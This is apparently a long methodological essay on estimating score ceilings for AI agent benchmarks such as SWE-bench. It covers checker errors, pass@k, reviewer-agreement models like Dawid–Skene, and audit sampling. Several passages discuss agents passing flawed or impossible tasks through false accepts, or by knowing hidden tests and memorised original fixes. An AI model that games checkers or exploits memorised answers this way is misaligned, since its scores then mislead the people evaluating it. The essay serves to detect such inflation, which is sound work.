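An agent can score above the ceiling by making mistakes if the checker rejects valid solutions and passes invalid ones on the same task. Every wrong label in a yes-or-no classification test has this effect, because it fails the right answer and passes the wrong one. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct. It notes that a score much above this would mean agreeing with the labelers' errors. It also notes that the estimate is based on 197 clips scored by one listener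 and isn't a hard ceiling.

A wrong reference answer, such as the inverted condition in Flipt, does the same in an agentic benchmark. The highest expected score any behavior could achieve is thus the average of the larger of αᵢ and βᵢ, which may exceed C. Suppose four of the 20 impossible tasks in the invented benchmark accept one common mistake. An agent that always makes this mistake but is otherwise ideal would average 89.5%, two points above the ceiling.

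### When average error rates mislead

If α and β are the average error rates and the agent is equally good at every task, the identity can also be solved for the agent's true success rate, which is (S − β)/(α − β). With the weak tests, a score of 56.5% gives (0.565 − 0.1)/(0.875 − 0.1), or 60%, as it should. A score above the ceiling gives an impossible rate above 100%, which must come from luck or a wrong assumption. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 100%, which is sensible for estimating accuracy but would hide the estimates above 100% that matter here.

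Agents are rarely equally good at every task. Suppose there are no weak tests and an agent solves all 170 sound tasks but would fail the other 30 even with perfect checkers. Its true success rate and its score are both 85%. The formula divides 85% by 87.5% and gives 97%. This is too high because the formula adjusts for correct solutions that were marked wrong, and this agent had none. In general, the average of aᵢαᵢ equals the average aᵢ times the average αᵢ, plus the covariance between them. Vague tasks may well also be harder, which would make the covariance positive.

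β also varies between agents. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that, on programming problems, weaker models were more likely to produce wrong programs that passed the standard tests. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) looked at 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. Stricter tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passing patches, with a median of 17.7% across agents.

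Those percentages are shares of passing patches, but they can be converted to values of β if we assume that the stricter tests are right and the original tests never reject valid work. If an agent passes 78% of the tasks and 10.8% of those passes are false, it passes about 28% of the tasks it gets wrong. If 23.2% are false, it passes about 45% of them. Two agents with the same score could therefore have quite different values of β. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises justifying any use of one set of error rates for several models.

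The ceiling avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on β, but it still varies with which valid solutions the ideal agent would choose. If programmers strongly prefer one reading of an ambiguous task and the tests accept that reading, ρ is close to 1, even if another reading is just as defensible.

Percentages from audits of failed runs also need to be converted to shares of all runs. Dong and colleagues audited 150 failed computer-use runs and found that 10.7% were valid work that the checker had rejected and 4.7% came from broken tasks, for a total of 15.3%. If that rate applied to an agent that fails 40% of its runs, these errors would account for about 6% of all its runs, so the ceiling could be at most about 94%, not 84.7%. It could be lower, because the agent may have made real mistakes on other tasks where the checker would also have rejected a valid solution.

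### Several attempts at each task

Some benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that an agent passes a task at least once in k attempts, rather than pass^k, the chance that it passes every time. Huang and colleagues compare an agent that passes every task in one of three runs with an agent that always passes a third of the tasks and never passes the rest. Both average 33%, but the first agent has a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of 0%, while the second has 33% on both.

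Extra attempts help the ideal agent on ambiguous tasks, because it can try the other reading. If it chooses afresh each time, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − αᵢ)ᵏ. For a task with two equal readings, this is 50% with one attempt and 87.5% with three. An impossible task stays at zero. The invented benchmark then has these ceilings:

| Attempts | Ceiling for pass@k | Ceiling for pass^k |
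|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 85% |

A pass@3 score of 89% would therefore be below the pass@3 ceiling, although it is above the ceiling for a single attempt. An agent that always picks the same reading of an ambiguous task gains nothing from further attempts, while one that switches readings after each attempt needs only two to pass all ten ambiguous tasks. Averaging the scores of several runs doesn't raise the ceiling, since each run still counts as a single attempt.

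Real agents' results also vary between runs for reasons unrelated to task errors. The GPT-5 agent that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested on OSWorld had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%, so it passed about 42% of tasks in some runs but not others. The gains from clearer instructions suggest that ambiguity explains part of this variation, but the agent's own inconsistency must explain some of it too.

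The chance of at least one false accept also grows with the number of attempts. If the checker passes 5% of invalid solutions to a task, independently each time, an agent that can't solve it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, proves that among problems where only one in N attempts passes, the expected share of those passes that are false grows with N. False accepts may therefore inflate a high pass@k more than a single-run score.

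### Counting passes on flawed tasks

The total score puts a lower bound on how many flawed tasks an agent passed. Let x be its pass rate on the flawed tasks and y its pass rate on the others. Then

S = (1 − q)y + qx

Since y can't be more than 1, the flawed tasks must supply whatever the others cannot:

x ≥ (S − (1 − q))/q

On the invented benchmark, a score of 91% means 182 passes. Even if the agent passed all 170 sound tasks, the other 12 passes must have come from the 30 flawed ones. The formula gives the same share, (0.91 − 0.85)/0.15 = 40%. Only ten of the flawed tasks are ambiguous, so the agent must have passed at least two of the supposedly impossible ones. Applying the formula to the impossible tasks alone, with q = 10%, gives (0.91 − 0.90)/0.10 = 10%, which is also two of the 20.

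The true numbers are probably higher, because few agents pass every sound task. If this agent failed ten sound tasks, it must have passed at least 22 flawed ones, including at least 12 impossible ones.

A lower score supports a weaker conclusion. At 88%, the agent has 176 passes and must have passed at least six flawed tasks, but all six could have been ambiguous. At 85% or below, it may not have passed any flawed tasks. Only a score above 90% shows that the agent passed at least one impossible task.

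This argument relies only on counting, so it needs no assumption about chance or about whether the agent's solutions were valid. It does need a correct list of flawed tasks, and it doesn't show why the agent passed those tasks. The passes might be false accepts or come from knowledge of the hidden tests, or some of the tasks might not be impossible. The bound is most useful when a model's developer publishes only a total, because with results for each task, anyone can count the passes directly.

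### Chance and uncertainty around the ceiling

Even if q and ρ are known exactly, an ideal agent's score will vary around 87.5% from run to run. The agent always passes the 170 sound tasks and always fails the 20 impossible ones, so only its results on the ten ambiguous tasks vary. If its choices on those tasks are independent, the number it passes follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.6 tasks, which is 0.8 percentage points of the total score. About 98% of runs will score between 86% and 89%. About 38% will score above the 87.5% ceiling, but none can score above 90%.

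The usual standard error of a score would be 2.3 points here, almost three times as large, but it includes sampling error, which doesn't affect the ceiling of these particular 200 tasks.

Results on the ambiguous tasks may not be independent. Perhaps one person wrote all ten, and the right reading of each depends on whether dates put the day or the month first. An agent that settles on one convention would pass all ten or none, and score 90% or 85%. The ceiling is still 87.5% on average, but the standard deviation rises to 2.5 points. If the agent always prefers the same convention, running it again won't reduce this uncertainty.

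In practice, q and ρ are estimates, from methods that the next sections describe. If their errors are independent, the variance of the estimated ceiling is approximately

Var(C) ≈ (1 − ρ)² Var(q) + q² Var(ρ)

If error-free reviewers examine a random 100 of the 200 tasks and find 15 flawed, the standard error of q is about 2.5 points, after correcting for the sample being half the benchmark. If a skilled programmer also attempts each of the 15 flawed tasks once without seeing the tests, the results would estimate ρ with a standard error of roughly 10 points.

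The uncertainty in q contributes 0.83 × 2.5, or about 2.1 points, and the uncertainty in ρ contributes 0.15 × 10, or 1.5 points. Together they give the ceiling a standard error of about 2.6 points, which rises to 2.7 with the variation between runs. A rough 95% range for an ideal agent's score is therefore 82% to 93%. This range includes 91%, a score that was out of reach when q and ρ were treated as exact. Running the agent more times would reduce only the 0.8 points of run-to-run variation. Choi and colleagues make the same point about judge models, where collecting more automated judgments can't remove the uncertainty in the human labels used for calibration.

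The conclusion is especially sensitive to the claim that some tasks are impossible. If a valid attempt had a 10% chance of meeting each of the 20 hidden requirements by guessing, the ceiling would rise only from 87.5% to 88.5%, but the ideal agent's chance of scoring at least 91% would rise from zero to about 2%. With a 20% chance per task, the ceiling would be 89.5%, and the ideal agent would score at least 91% in about 15% of runs.

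## Combining the judgments of several human reviewers

The most direct way to find flawed tasks is to have skilled people read them, but reviewers often disagree. In the 2024 review that produced SWE-bench Verified, three software developers judged each of 1,699 tasks. According to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, which reuses their verdicts, all three agreed about the issue text on 1,110 tasks and about the tests on only 981. The share of tasks with unfair tests is about 19% if all three developers must flag a task and 61% if one flag is enough.

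### Simple combining rules

The any-flag rule counts a task as flawed if at least one reviewer flags it, and the majority rule counts it if more than half do. If reviewers give grades, an auditor can also compare each task's worst grade with a cutoff. This worst-severity rule is often equivalent to the any-flag rule. For example, if a grade of 2 or more counts as a flag, the highest of three grades is at least 2 exactly when at least one reviewer has flagged the task. Similarly, comparing the middle grade with the same cutoff is equivalent to a majority vote.

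Suppose each of three reviewers has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so each flags 80% of the flawed tasks and 10% of the sound ones. Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently. The rules would then give these flaw rates on average:

| True flaw rate | Any flag | Majority | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 30.7% | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 41.5% | 20.2% | 10.3% |
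| 40% | 55.9% | 37.5% | 20.5% |

The any-flag rule would count 27% of the tasks in a flawless benchmark as flawed, and adding reviewers would increase that share, to 47% with six. The majority rule gives an almost exact estimate when the true flaw rate is 20%, but this is partly luck. Out of 1,000 tasks, it wrongly counts 22 sound ones as flawed and misses 21 flawed ones, so the errors nearly cancel. At other flaw rates they don't.

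The any-flag rule is much better for removing flawed tasks from a benchmark than for estimating how many there are. With a true flaw rate of 20%, it would leave 585 of the 1,000 tasks, and fewer than two of them would be flawed. It would also discard 217 sound tasks, which may not matter if there are plenty to choose from. OpenAI used the rule to filter tasks in 2024, so the 68.3% that it removed is not an estimate of SWE-bench's flaw rate. OpenAI described the filtering as probably overzealous.

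### The Dawid–Skene model

A better estimate would account for how reliable each reviewer is, but measuring that seems to require knowing which tasks are really flawed. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved the same problem in medicine, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Their method estimates the true answers and the doctors' error rates together.

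For a benchmark, the model gives each task i a hidden status, flawed or sound. A share q of the tasks are flawed, in whatever sense the reviewers were asked to judge. Reviewer j has sensitivity sⱼ and specificity tⱼ, and yᵢⱼ is 1 if that reviewer flags task i and 0 otherwise. The model assumes that once the status is fixed, one reviewer's verdict carries no information about another's. The chance of a particular set of verdicts is then a simple product, which is Fᵢ if the task is flawed and Gᵢ if it is sound:

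Fᵢ = ∏ⱼ sⱼ^yᵢⱼ (1 − sⱼ)^(1 − yᵢⱼ)

Gᵢ = ∏ⱼ (1 − tⱼ)^yᵢⱼ tⱼ^(1 − yᵢⱼ)

Since the status is unknown, the likelihood of all the verdicts adds up both possibilities for each task:

L = ∏ᵢ [qFᵢ + (1 − q)Gᵢ]

If q and the error rates are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability wᵢ that task i is flawed:

wᵢ = qFᵢ / [qFᵢ + (1 − q)Gᵢ]

For the three reviewers above and a flaw rate of 20%, a flawed task gets exactly two flags with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. A sound task gets two with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%. Sound tasks are four times as common, so the probability that a task with two flags is flawed is 0.2 × 0.384 / (0.2 × 0.384 + 0.8 × 0.027), or 78%. The expected results for 1,000 tasks are:

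| Flags | Flawed tasks | Sound tasks | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 583.2 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 19.2 | 194.4 | 9% |
| 2 | 76.8 | 21.6 | 78% |
| 3 | 102.4 | 0.8 | 99% |

A single flag is thus weak evidence, and most tasks counted by the any-flag rule have only one. To estimate the flaw rate, an auditor should add up the tasks' probabilities of being flawed rather than rounding each one to yes or no. Here they sum to 200 tasks, as they should.

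When reviewers differ in skill, the model's result may differ from the majority vote. The following example is adapted from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014). Again 20% of the tasks are flawed. Two weak reviewers flag a task, one with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.6, the other with 0.65 and 0.7. A stronger reviewer, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, doesn't flag it. The probability of a flaw is only 11%, because the weak reviewers flag many sound tasks and the stronger one seldom misses a flaw.

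### Estimating everything at once

In practice q, sⱼ and tⱼ are unknown too. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm finds them by alternating between two steps. The E-step uses the current error rates to compute wᵢ for every task, with the formula above. The M-step treats each wᵢ as a fractional count of flawed tasks and works out the rates again:

q = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ

sⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢⱼ / Σᵢ wᵢ

tⱼ = Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ)(1 − yᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ)

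The new sensitivity, for example, is the number of probably flawed tasks that the reviewer flagged, divided by the number of probably flawed tasks.

The algorithm can start with wᵢ set to the share of reviewers who flagged the task. For the 1,000 tasks above, with the flags spread evenly over the reviewers, the first M-step gives a flaw rate of 24%, a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.91. With these values, the next E-step lowers the probability that a task with one flag is flawed from 33% to 20%, and raises it for a task with two flags from 67% to 86%. The second M-step then gives 23.5%, 0.73 and 0.91. No round can reduce the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". After a few dozen rounds the estimates settle at the true values of 20%, 0.8 and 0.9, although the algorithm was given no correct answers. Real counts would scatter around the expected counts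 used here, so real estimates would differ somewhat from the true values.

### What later models add

Some flaws are easier to see than others. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD, a model in which every item has its own difficulty. A labeler of skill a judges an item of difficulty 1/b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−ab))

For a very hard item b is close to zero, and even a skilled labeler is right only half the time. For an easy one, almost everyone is right. Whitehill and colleagues fitted the model with a version of EM. They tested it on simulated labels from 50 labelers for 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the images wrong, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. (The paper puts the ratio of good to bad labelers at 25 to 1, but a majority vote would hardly ever fail with so many good ones, so it was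 presumably the reverse.)

GLAD is less suited to benchmark audits than these results suggest. It gives each labeler a single skill parameter, so it can't describe a reviewer who misses many flaws but almost never flags a sound task, which may be a common type. It also has to estimate each task's difficulty, and three verdicts reveal little about it.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) deals with annotators who pick careless labels to finish quickly and earn more. In the MACE model, an annotator either reports the true label or ignores the item and answers from habit. If a reviewer pays attention with probability c and otherwise flags tasks at a rate g, the sensitivity is c + (1 − c)g and the specificity is c + (1 − c)(1 − g). The reviewers in the worked example fit this model with c = 0.7 and g = 1/3. For yes-or-no verdicts, MACE is mathematically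 much the same as Dawid–Skene, but it separates how often a reviewer is careless from what the reviewer does when careless. Hovy and colleagues report that it performs well even with adversarial annotators. Such annotators are probably less of a worry among paid, trained developers than among anonymous online workers.

Bayesian versions add prior beliefs about the flaw rate and the error rates, which helps when each reviewer has seen few flawed tasks. The 93 developers in the 2024 review submitted about 5,100 verdicts on each criterion, or about 55 each. If a fifth of the tasks were flawed, each developer saw about 11 flawed ones. A sensitivity estimated from 11 tasks has a standard error of roughly 12 percentage points, even when the flawed tasks are known. A hierarchical model treats the reviewers as draws from a common population, so it pulls extreme estimates toward the average. *Data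 coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the manual for the statistics program Stan, suggests mild priors that, for yes-or-no verdicts, are equivalent to expecting reviewers to be right about 83% of the time. With flat priors, the most probable values are the same as the EM estimates.

The model is still used for AI benchmarks. *DialToM* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand people's states of mind in conversation, used it to settle its labels and then dropped items without a clear answer. It kept only 54% of the items for the harder of its two tasks. Dropping doubtful items is reasonable for building a clean set of questions, but an audit that did so would lose the tasks whose status is in doubt.

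### When the verdicts determine the answer

The verdicts of two reviewers are not enough to determine the flaw rate. Two reviewers like those in the example would both flag 13.6% of the tasks, and exactly one of them would flag 20.8%. A flaw rate of 20% fits these figures, but so does a rate of 15% with a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.88, or a rate of 40% with a sensitivity of 0.58 and a specificity of 0.99. Reviewing more tasks would not show which rate is correct, because all three predict the same results.

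Three reviewers can produce eight possible sets of verdicts, and since the shares of these sets add up to 100%, seven of them are free to vary. The model also has seven unknowns: the flaw rate and two error rates for each reviewer. The shares are just enough to estimate these unknowns, provided that some tasks are flawed and some sound, and that every reviewer does better or worse than chance. One ambiguity remains, because the model fits equally well if the flawed and sound groups are swapped. In the example, a flaw rate of 80% with a sensitivity of 0.1 and a specificity of 0.2 also fits perfectly. We can rule this out by assuming that reviewers flag flawed tasks more often than sound ones, so that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

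Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, prove the corresponding result for repeated verdicts from a single judge model. It requires at least three independent verdicts per item, and the false positive and false negative rates must add up to less than 1. The paper's estimates of the share of positive items were off by 34 percentage points on average when the two rates added up to more than 0.8, compared with 3 points when they added up to less than 0.2.

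With three reviewers per task, the model has seven unknowns and the data provide seven free shares, so no degrees of freedom remain to test the model. An auditor must therefore assume that the reviewers made their mistakes independently.

### Shared blind spots and shared summaries

Suppose a quarter of the flawed tasks contain a subtle flaw that none of the reviewers knows to look for. The reviewers flag these tasks 10% of the time, as often as they flag sound ones, and judge all other tasks as before. The model therefore counts the subtly flawed tasks as sound. It estimates a flaw rate of 15% instead of 20%, and a sensitivity of 0.8 instead of the true average of 0.625. The model still fits the verdicts perfectly, and adding a hundred reviewers with the same blind spot would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

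A shared source of information can do similar damage. Let the three reviewers see the same AI summary of each task. For half the tasks, all of them adopt its verdict, and for the rest they judge independently. If the AI is exactly as accurate as they are, each reviewer's own error rates stay the same. But the reviewers now agree much more often, and the model takes the agreement as a sign of accuracy:

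| | True value | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw rate | 20% | 22% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Probability of a flaw after three flags | 76% | 99.9% |
| Probability of a flaw after no flags | 3.1% | 0.02% |

The estimated flaw rate happens to be nearly right, but the model is severely overconfident about individual tasks. An AI that missed more flaws than the reviewers would also lower the estimated flaw rate.

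One can express the loss as an effective number of reviewers. If two reviewers' verdicts on tasks of the same status have a correlation r, then N reviewers carry about as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. In the example r is 0.5, so the three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. Zhang and Martinez measured this effect in AI judges by asking seven models for ten verdicts on each item. On the more balanced of two test sets, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A statistical model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings they tried. Verdicts from different people should be less correlated than repeated verdicts from one model, but three verdicts per item are too few to estimate r. In Zhang and Martinez's analysis, estimating the correlation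 along with the other unknowns generally takes five.

Five verdicts still wouldn't reveal a flaw that every reviewer overlooks. The method in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (2025) wouldn't reveal it either, because it models the correlations between experts but treats their majority vote as the truth. Finding such a flaw requires evidence from outside the group, such as verdicts from reviewers with different training or a valid solution that the tests reject.

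In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers judge each task that an AI had flagged. The engineers sensibly formed an opinion before looking at the AI's analysis, but they assigned their labels only afterwards. A Dawid–Skene fit should therefore use their first opinions, if OpenAI recorded them.

### The 2024 review of SWE-bench

The developers who screened SWE-bench in 2024 graded each task on two criteria. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, summarize the scale roughly as follows:

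| Grade | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Requirements are clear | Cover all reasonable solutions |
| 1 | An experienced developer can fill the gaps | Cover most solutions but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, with several possible readings | Miss several reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to solve without more information | Far too narrow or too broad |

OpenAI's engineers first carefully graded 50 tasks themselves. Applicants had to pass a test based on these tasks and received detailed feedback. They didn't have to know the software projects beforehand but had time to study them.

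One example of what the reviewers were looking for is a task in which scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores a setting called `copy`. The user who reported this asks whether it is intended. To pass the hidden test, an agent must make the program warn that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the developers chose in a later discussion.

OpenAI's worst-severity rule flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issue text and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed only 68.3% of the tasks in total, so at least 31% must have been flagged for both problems.

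Other researchers have combined the same verdicts differently. Oliva and colleagues used a majority vote, and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* kept only the tasks on which all three reviewers agreed. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) followed OpenAI's guidelines for tasks in other programming languages and assigned two annotators to each task, who conferred until they agreed on one label. OpenAI released its annotations, but nobody seems to have published a Dawid–Skene analysis of them.

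The published figures allow a rough one. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* provides enough detail to work out how many tasks got no flags and how many got three:

| | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| No flags | about 1,049 | about 660 |
| One or two flags | 589 | 718 |
| Three flags | about 61 | about 321 |

Oliva and colleagues also computed Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. They report 0.41 for the tests but give two different values for the issue text, 0.24 and 0.21. Combining α with the counts shows roughly how many of the disputed tasks had one flag and how many had two. If the reviewers had the same sensitivity and specificity on average and made their mistakes independently, the Dawid–Skene estimate for the tests is a flaw rate of 40%, with a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of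 0.86.

This estimate is sensitive to rounding. An α reported as 0.41 could be between 0.405 and 0.415, and over that range the estimated flaw rate goes from 33% to 49%. For the issue text, the two published values of α and their rounding give a range of about 9% to 26%. Someone with the raw annotations could estimate both rates much more precisely. But both ranges are well below the any-flag figures of 61.1% and 38.3%, which suggests that many of the tasks OpenAI removed were sound.

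As Passonneau and Carpenter point out, agreement measures like α can be low even for accurate annotators when one answer is much more common than the other. If only 5% of tasks were flawed, two reviewers who were right 90% of the time on both flawed and sound tasks would have an α of about 0.25. The three reviewers in the worked example, who are fairly good, would have an α of only 0.43, although the usual standard treats anything below about 0.67 as too unreliable to use. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since reviewers can make the same mistake.

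There is evidence that the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two authors rechecked the unanimous verdicts and removed those that broke OpenAI's criteria. They removed 148 tasks because of the tests, mainly ones where all three reviewers had accepted a test that requires an exact error message the issue never mentions. That is more than a fifth of the tasks with no flags. If the reviewers had made mistakes independently, at the error rates estimated above, all three should have missed a flaw in only about 3 to 16 tasks. The two authors removed another 34 tasks because of the issue text, mainly because essential information was available only through an external link.

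Some of these may be harmless, for instance if the wording of the error message follows an obvious pattern in the code. The authors also dropped a few tasks because they couldn't agree among themselves. Even so, the gap is too large to explain by chance. Reviewers who had all trained on the same 50 tasks may well have learned to look for the same things. If all 148 tests are unfair, the Dawid–Skene estimate for the tests is about nine points too low.

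OpenAI's screen was therefore probably both too strict and too lenient. Requiring three clean verdicts removes nearly every flaw that reviewers overlook at random, but it also discards many sound tasks and does little about flaws that most reviewers don't recognize. Those remaining flaws would help explain why OpenAI found unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified when it re-examined part of the benchmark in 2026.

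### When a task has no true status

Dawid–Skene attributes every disagreement to reviewer error. OpenAI used the worst grade because reviewers can easily miss a problem, but also because the problems themselves can be ambiguous, which is not reviewer error. If a test rejects one unusual but defensible solution, one developer may call the task fair and another unfair without either having overlooked anything.

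Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, take the opposite approach and treat disagreement as information about the item. They use it to estimate the Bayes error. If cᵢ is the probability that item i belongs to the first of two classes, the best guess is wrong with probability cᵢ or 1 − cᵢ, whichever is smaller. The Bayes error is therefore approximately

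B = (1/n) Σᵢ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ)

The formula requires only the probabilities, not a classifier or the items themselves. One can estimate each probability by asking many people to label the item and taking the share who choose the first class. Ishida and colleagues suggest that a model which beats the Bayes error may have overfitted to the test set, much as a score above the noise ceiling may indicate memorization.

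To apply this to an agentic benchmark, one should ask programmers how they would read a task, not whether they think it is flawed. Suppose 70% of them would choose one design and 30% another, and the tests accept only the design the original developer chose. If original developers choose in the same proportions, an agent that always picks the popular design will pass 70% of such tasks, while one that picks each design as often as programmers do will pass 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. The formula gives the first, higher ceiling.

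Three answers per task are far too few to estimate B this way. If programmers are evenly split on a task, its true contribution to B is 50%. But three programmers will all agree a quarter of the time, giving an estimate of zero, and will otherwise split two to one, giving an estimate of one third. The average estimate is 25%, half the true value. Ishida and colleagues prove a limit on this bias that shrinks as the number of labelers grows, but for three labelers and 1,699 items the limit is about 1.5, which is useless because B can't exceed 0.5. They also show how to remove the bias if one knows which answer is more likely for each item.

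Applying the formula directly to the 2024 verdicts gives 14% for the tests and 12% for the issue text. These figures estimate how often the best possible guess about a new reviewer's verdict would be wrong, not how often valid solutions fail. They also include reviewers' mistakes. In the worked example, the same calculation gives 10% even though every task is definitely flawed or definitely sound.

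Reviewers can disagree because a task is ambiguous or because some of them made a mistake. Their verdicts alone can't distinguish the two, but whether they still disagree after seeing the same evidence can. If one reviewer produces a valid patch that the tests reject, and the others change their minds after seeing it, they had missed something. If everyone has seen the patch and they still disagree about whether it is a fair answer to the issue, the task is ambiguous.

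Oliva and colleagues offer indirect evidence. Seven of them and their colleagues spent about 880 hours grading 840 tasks from a similar dataset, with two people per task, and their α never reached 0.67. Agreement about tests was highest in the first week, when many of the tasks came from a project they had already discussed at length. It was lowest, slightly below zero, on a project that none of them knew well. If the disagreement had been due only to ambiguity in the tasks, familiarity should have made little difference, so at least some of it was probably error. But they may also have learned to apply the same threshold during the earlier discussions.

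When tasks are ambiguous, a model that assumes each has a single correct label will underrate a careful reviewer who consistently takes a minority view. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that filtering out supposedly careless annotators can distort the label distribution that Ishida and colleagues' formula depends on.

Many of the disputed tasks in the 2024 review may lie near the line between grades 1 and 2, where the tests accept most solutions but not all. Stan's manual mentions an extension of Dawid–Skene for this case, in which each task has a position on a continuous scale and cut points divide the scale into grades. The ceiling, though, depends only on how many valid solutions the tests reject, not on where the line is.

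## Choosing tasks to audit and correcting for auditors' mistakes

Careful review took Oliva and colleagues about an hour per task, so auditors often review only part of a benchmark, usually starting with the tasks that models fail. OpenAI did this in 2026 with the 138 tasks that o3 could not solve consistently. This finds flaws efficiently, since a test that rejects valid solutions will cause failures, but it can't show how common the flaws are across the whole benchmark.

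### What an audit of failures misses

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks. An agent fails 120 of them, and reviewers find that 54 of the 120 have tests that reject valid solutions. If the reviewers are right, at least 54 of the 500 tasks, or 10.8%, have this flaw. The true rate is probably higher, because an agent can pass a flawed task by guessing a hidden function name, choosing the interpretation that the tests accept, or remembering the original fix.

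Nobody has audited the 380 passed tasks, so strictly speaking any number of them could be flawed, and the benchmark's flaw rate could be anywhere from 10.8% to 86.8%. Choi and colleagues give the general form of these bounds. It would be wrong to apply the 45% found among the failed tasks to the whole benchmark, because failed tasks are more likely to be flawed. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, which arises when only patients with a suspicious test result get the definitive examination.

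Underestimating the flaw rate makes the estimated ceiling too high. The error is usually modest, since the flawed tasks that agents pass tend to be those where valid work has a good chance of passing. The error can be larger when a model has memorized the original fixes, because it can then pass tasks that nobody could solve from the description, and an audit of its failures would skip those tasks. The auditor would then set the ceiling too high and might not notice that the model's score exceeds the true ceiling.

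An audit of failed runs also misses most false accepts, because false accepts are runs that passed. *VerifierBench* reports that the program reading Terminal-Bench's test output counted skipped tests as passed, which caused false accepts in 35 tasks. An auditor who looked only at failed runs would have had little reason to notice this error.

To find cases where a checker accepts a wrong solution, auditors have to examine passed runs or test the checker on solutions they know to be wrong. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made wrong solutions by deleting one added line from a reference patch, cutting a reference script short or corrupting one output file, and then ran the official checkers on them. When a checker accepted one, they inspected it by hand, because the change might not have broken the solution.

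### Adding a random sample of passed tasks

The remedy is to review all the failed tasks and a random sample of the passed ones. Suppose the reviewers draw 76 of the 380 passed tasks, or one in five, and find four with tests that reject valid solutions. Each of the four represents five tasks, so about 20 of the passed tasks are flawed. Adding the 54 flawed tasks from the failed group gives about 74 out of 500, a flaw rate of 14.8%.

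In general, if group j has Nⱼ of the benchmark's N tasks, and reviewers examine nⱼ of them and find fⱼ flawed, the estimate is

q = Σⱼ (Nⱼ/N)(fⱼ/nⱼ)

Without the weights, the reviewers would report that 30% of tasks were flawed (58 of the 196 they examined), twice the proper estimate.

The failed tasks add no sampling error, because the reviewers examined all of them. Sampling the passed tasks gives the estimate a standard error of about 1.75 points, so the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 11.4% to 18.2%. That approximation is poor here because the sample contains only four flawed tasks. An exact calculation gives between 7 and 46 flawed tasks among all the passed ones, so the overall flaw rate is between 12.2% and 20%.

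The estimate is most precise when each group's share of the reviews is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the verdicts within it. With 196 reviews, that means auditing about 81 failed tasks and 115 passed ones, which would cut the standard error to about 1.5 points, lower than if the auditors reviewed every failed task. But auditors who also want to repair the benchmark may prefer to review every failed task, because that gives them a complete list of the flaws behind the failures.

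Allocating reviews poorly can increase the error in an accuracy estimate. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 reviewed answers, the typical error in the estimate of the model's accuracy was 4.6 points when they sampled equally from every group and 2.5 points when they sampled in proportion to group size.

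Auditors can also make some tasks more likely to be reviewed than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. A model's risk score makes some posts more likely to enter the sample, and the estimate divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection. Because every post has at least a small chance of selection and the score isn't used to decide whether a post breaks the rules, a bad score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A benchmark auditor could sample tasks in the same way, using an AI model's score for how likely each task is to contain an error.

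### How an AI auditor works

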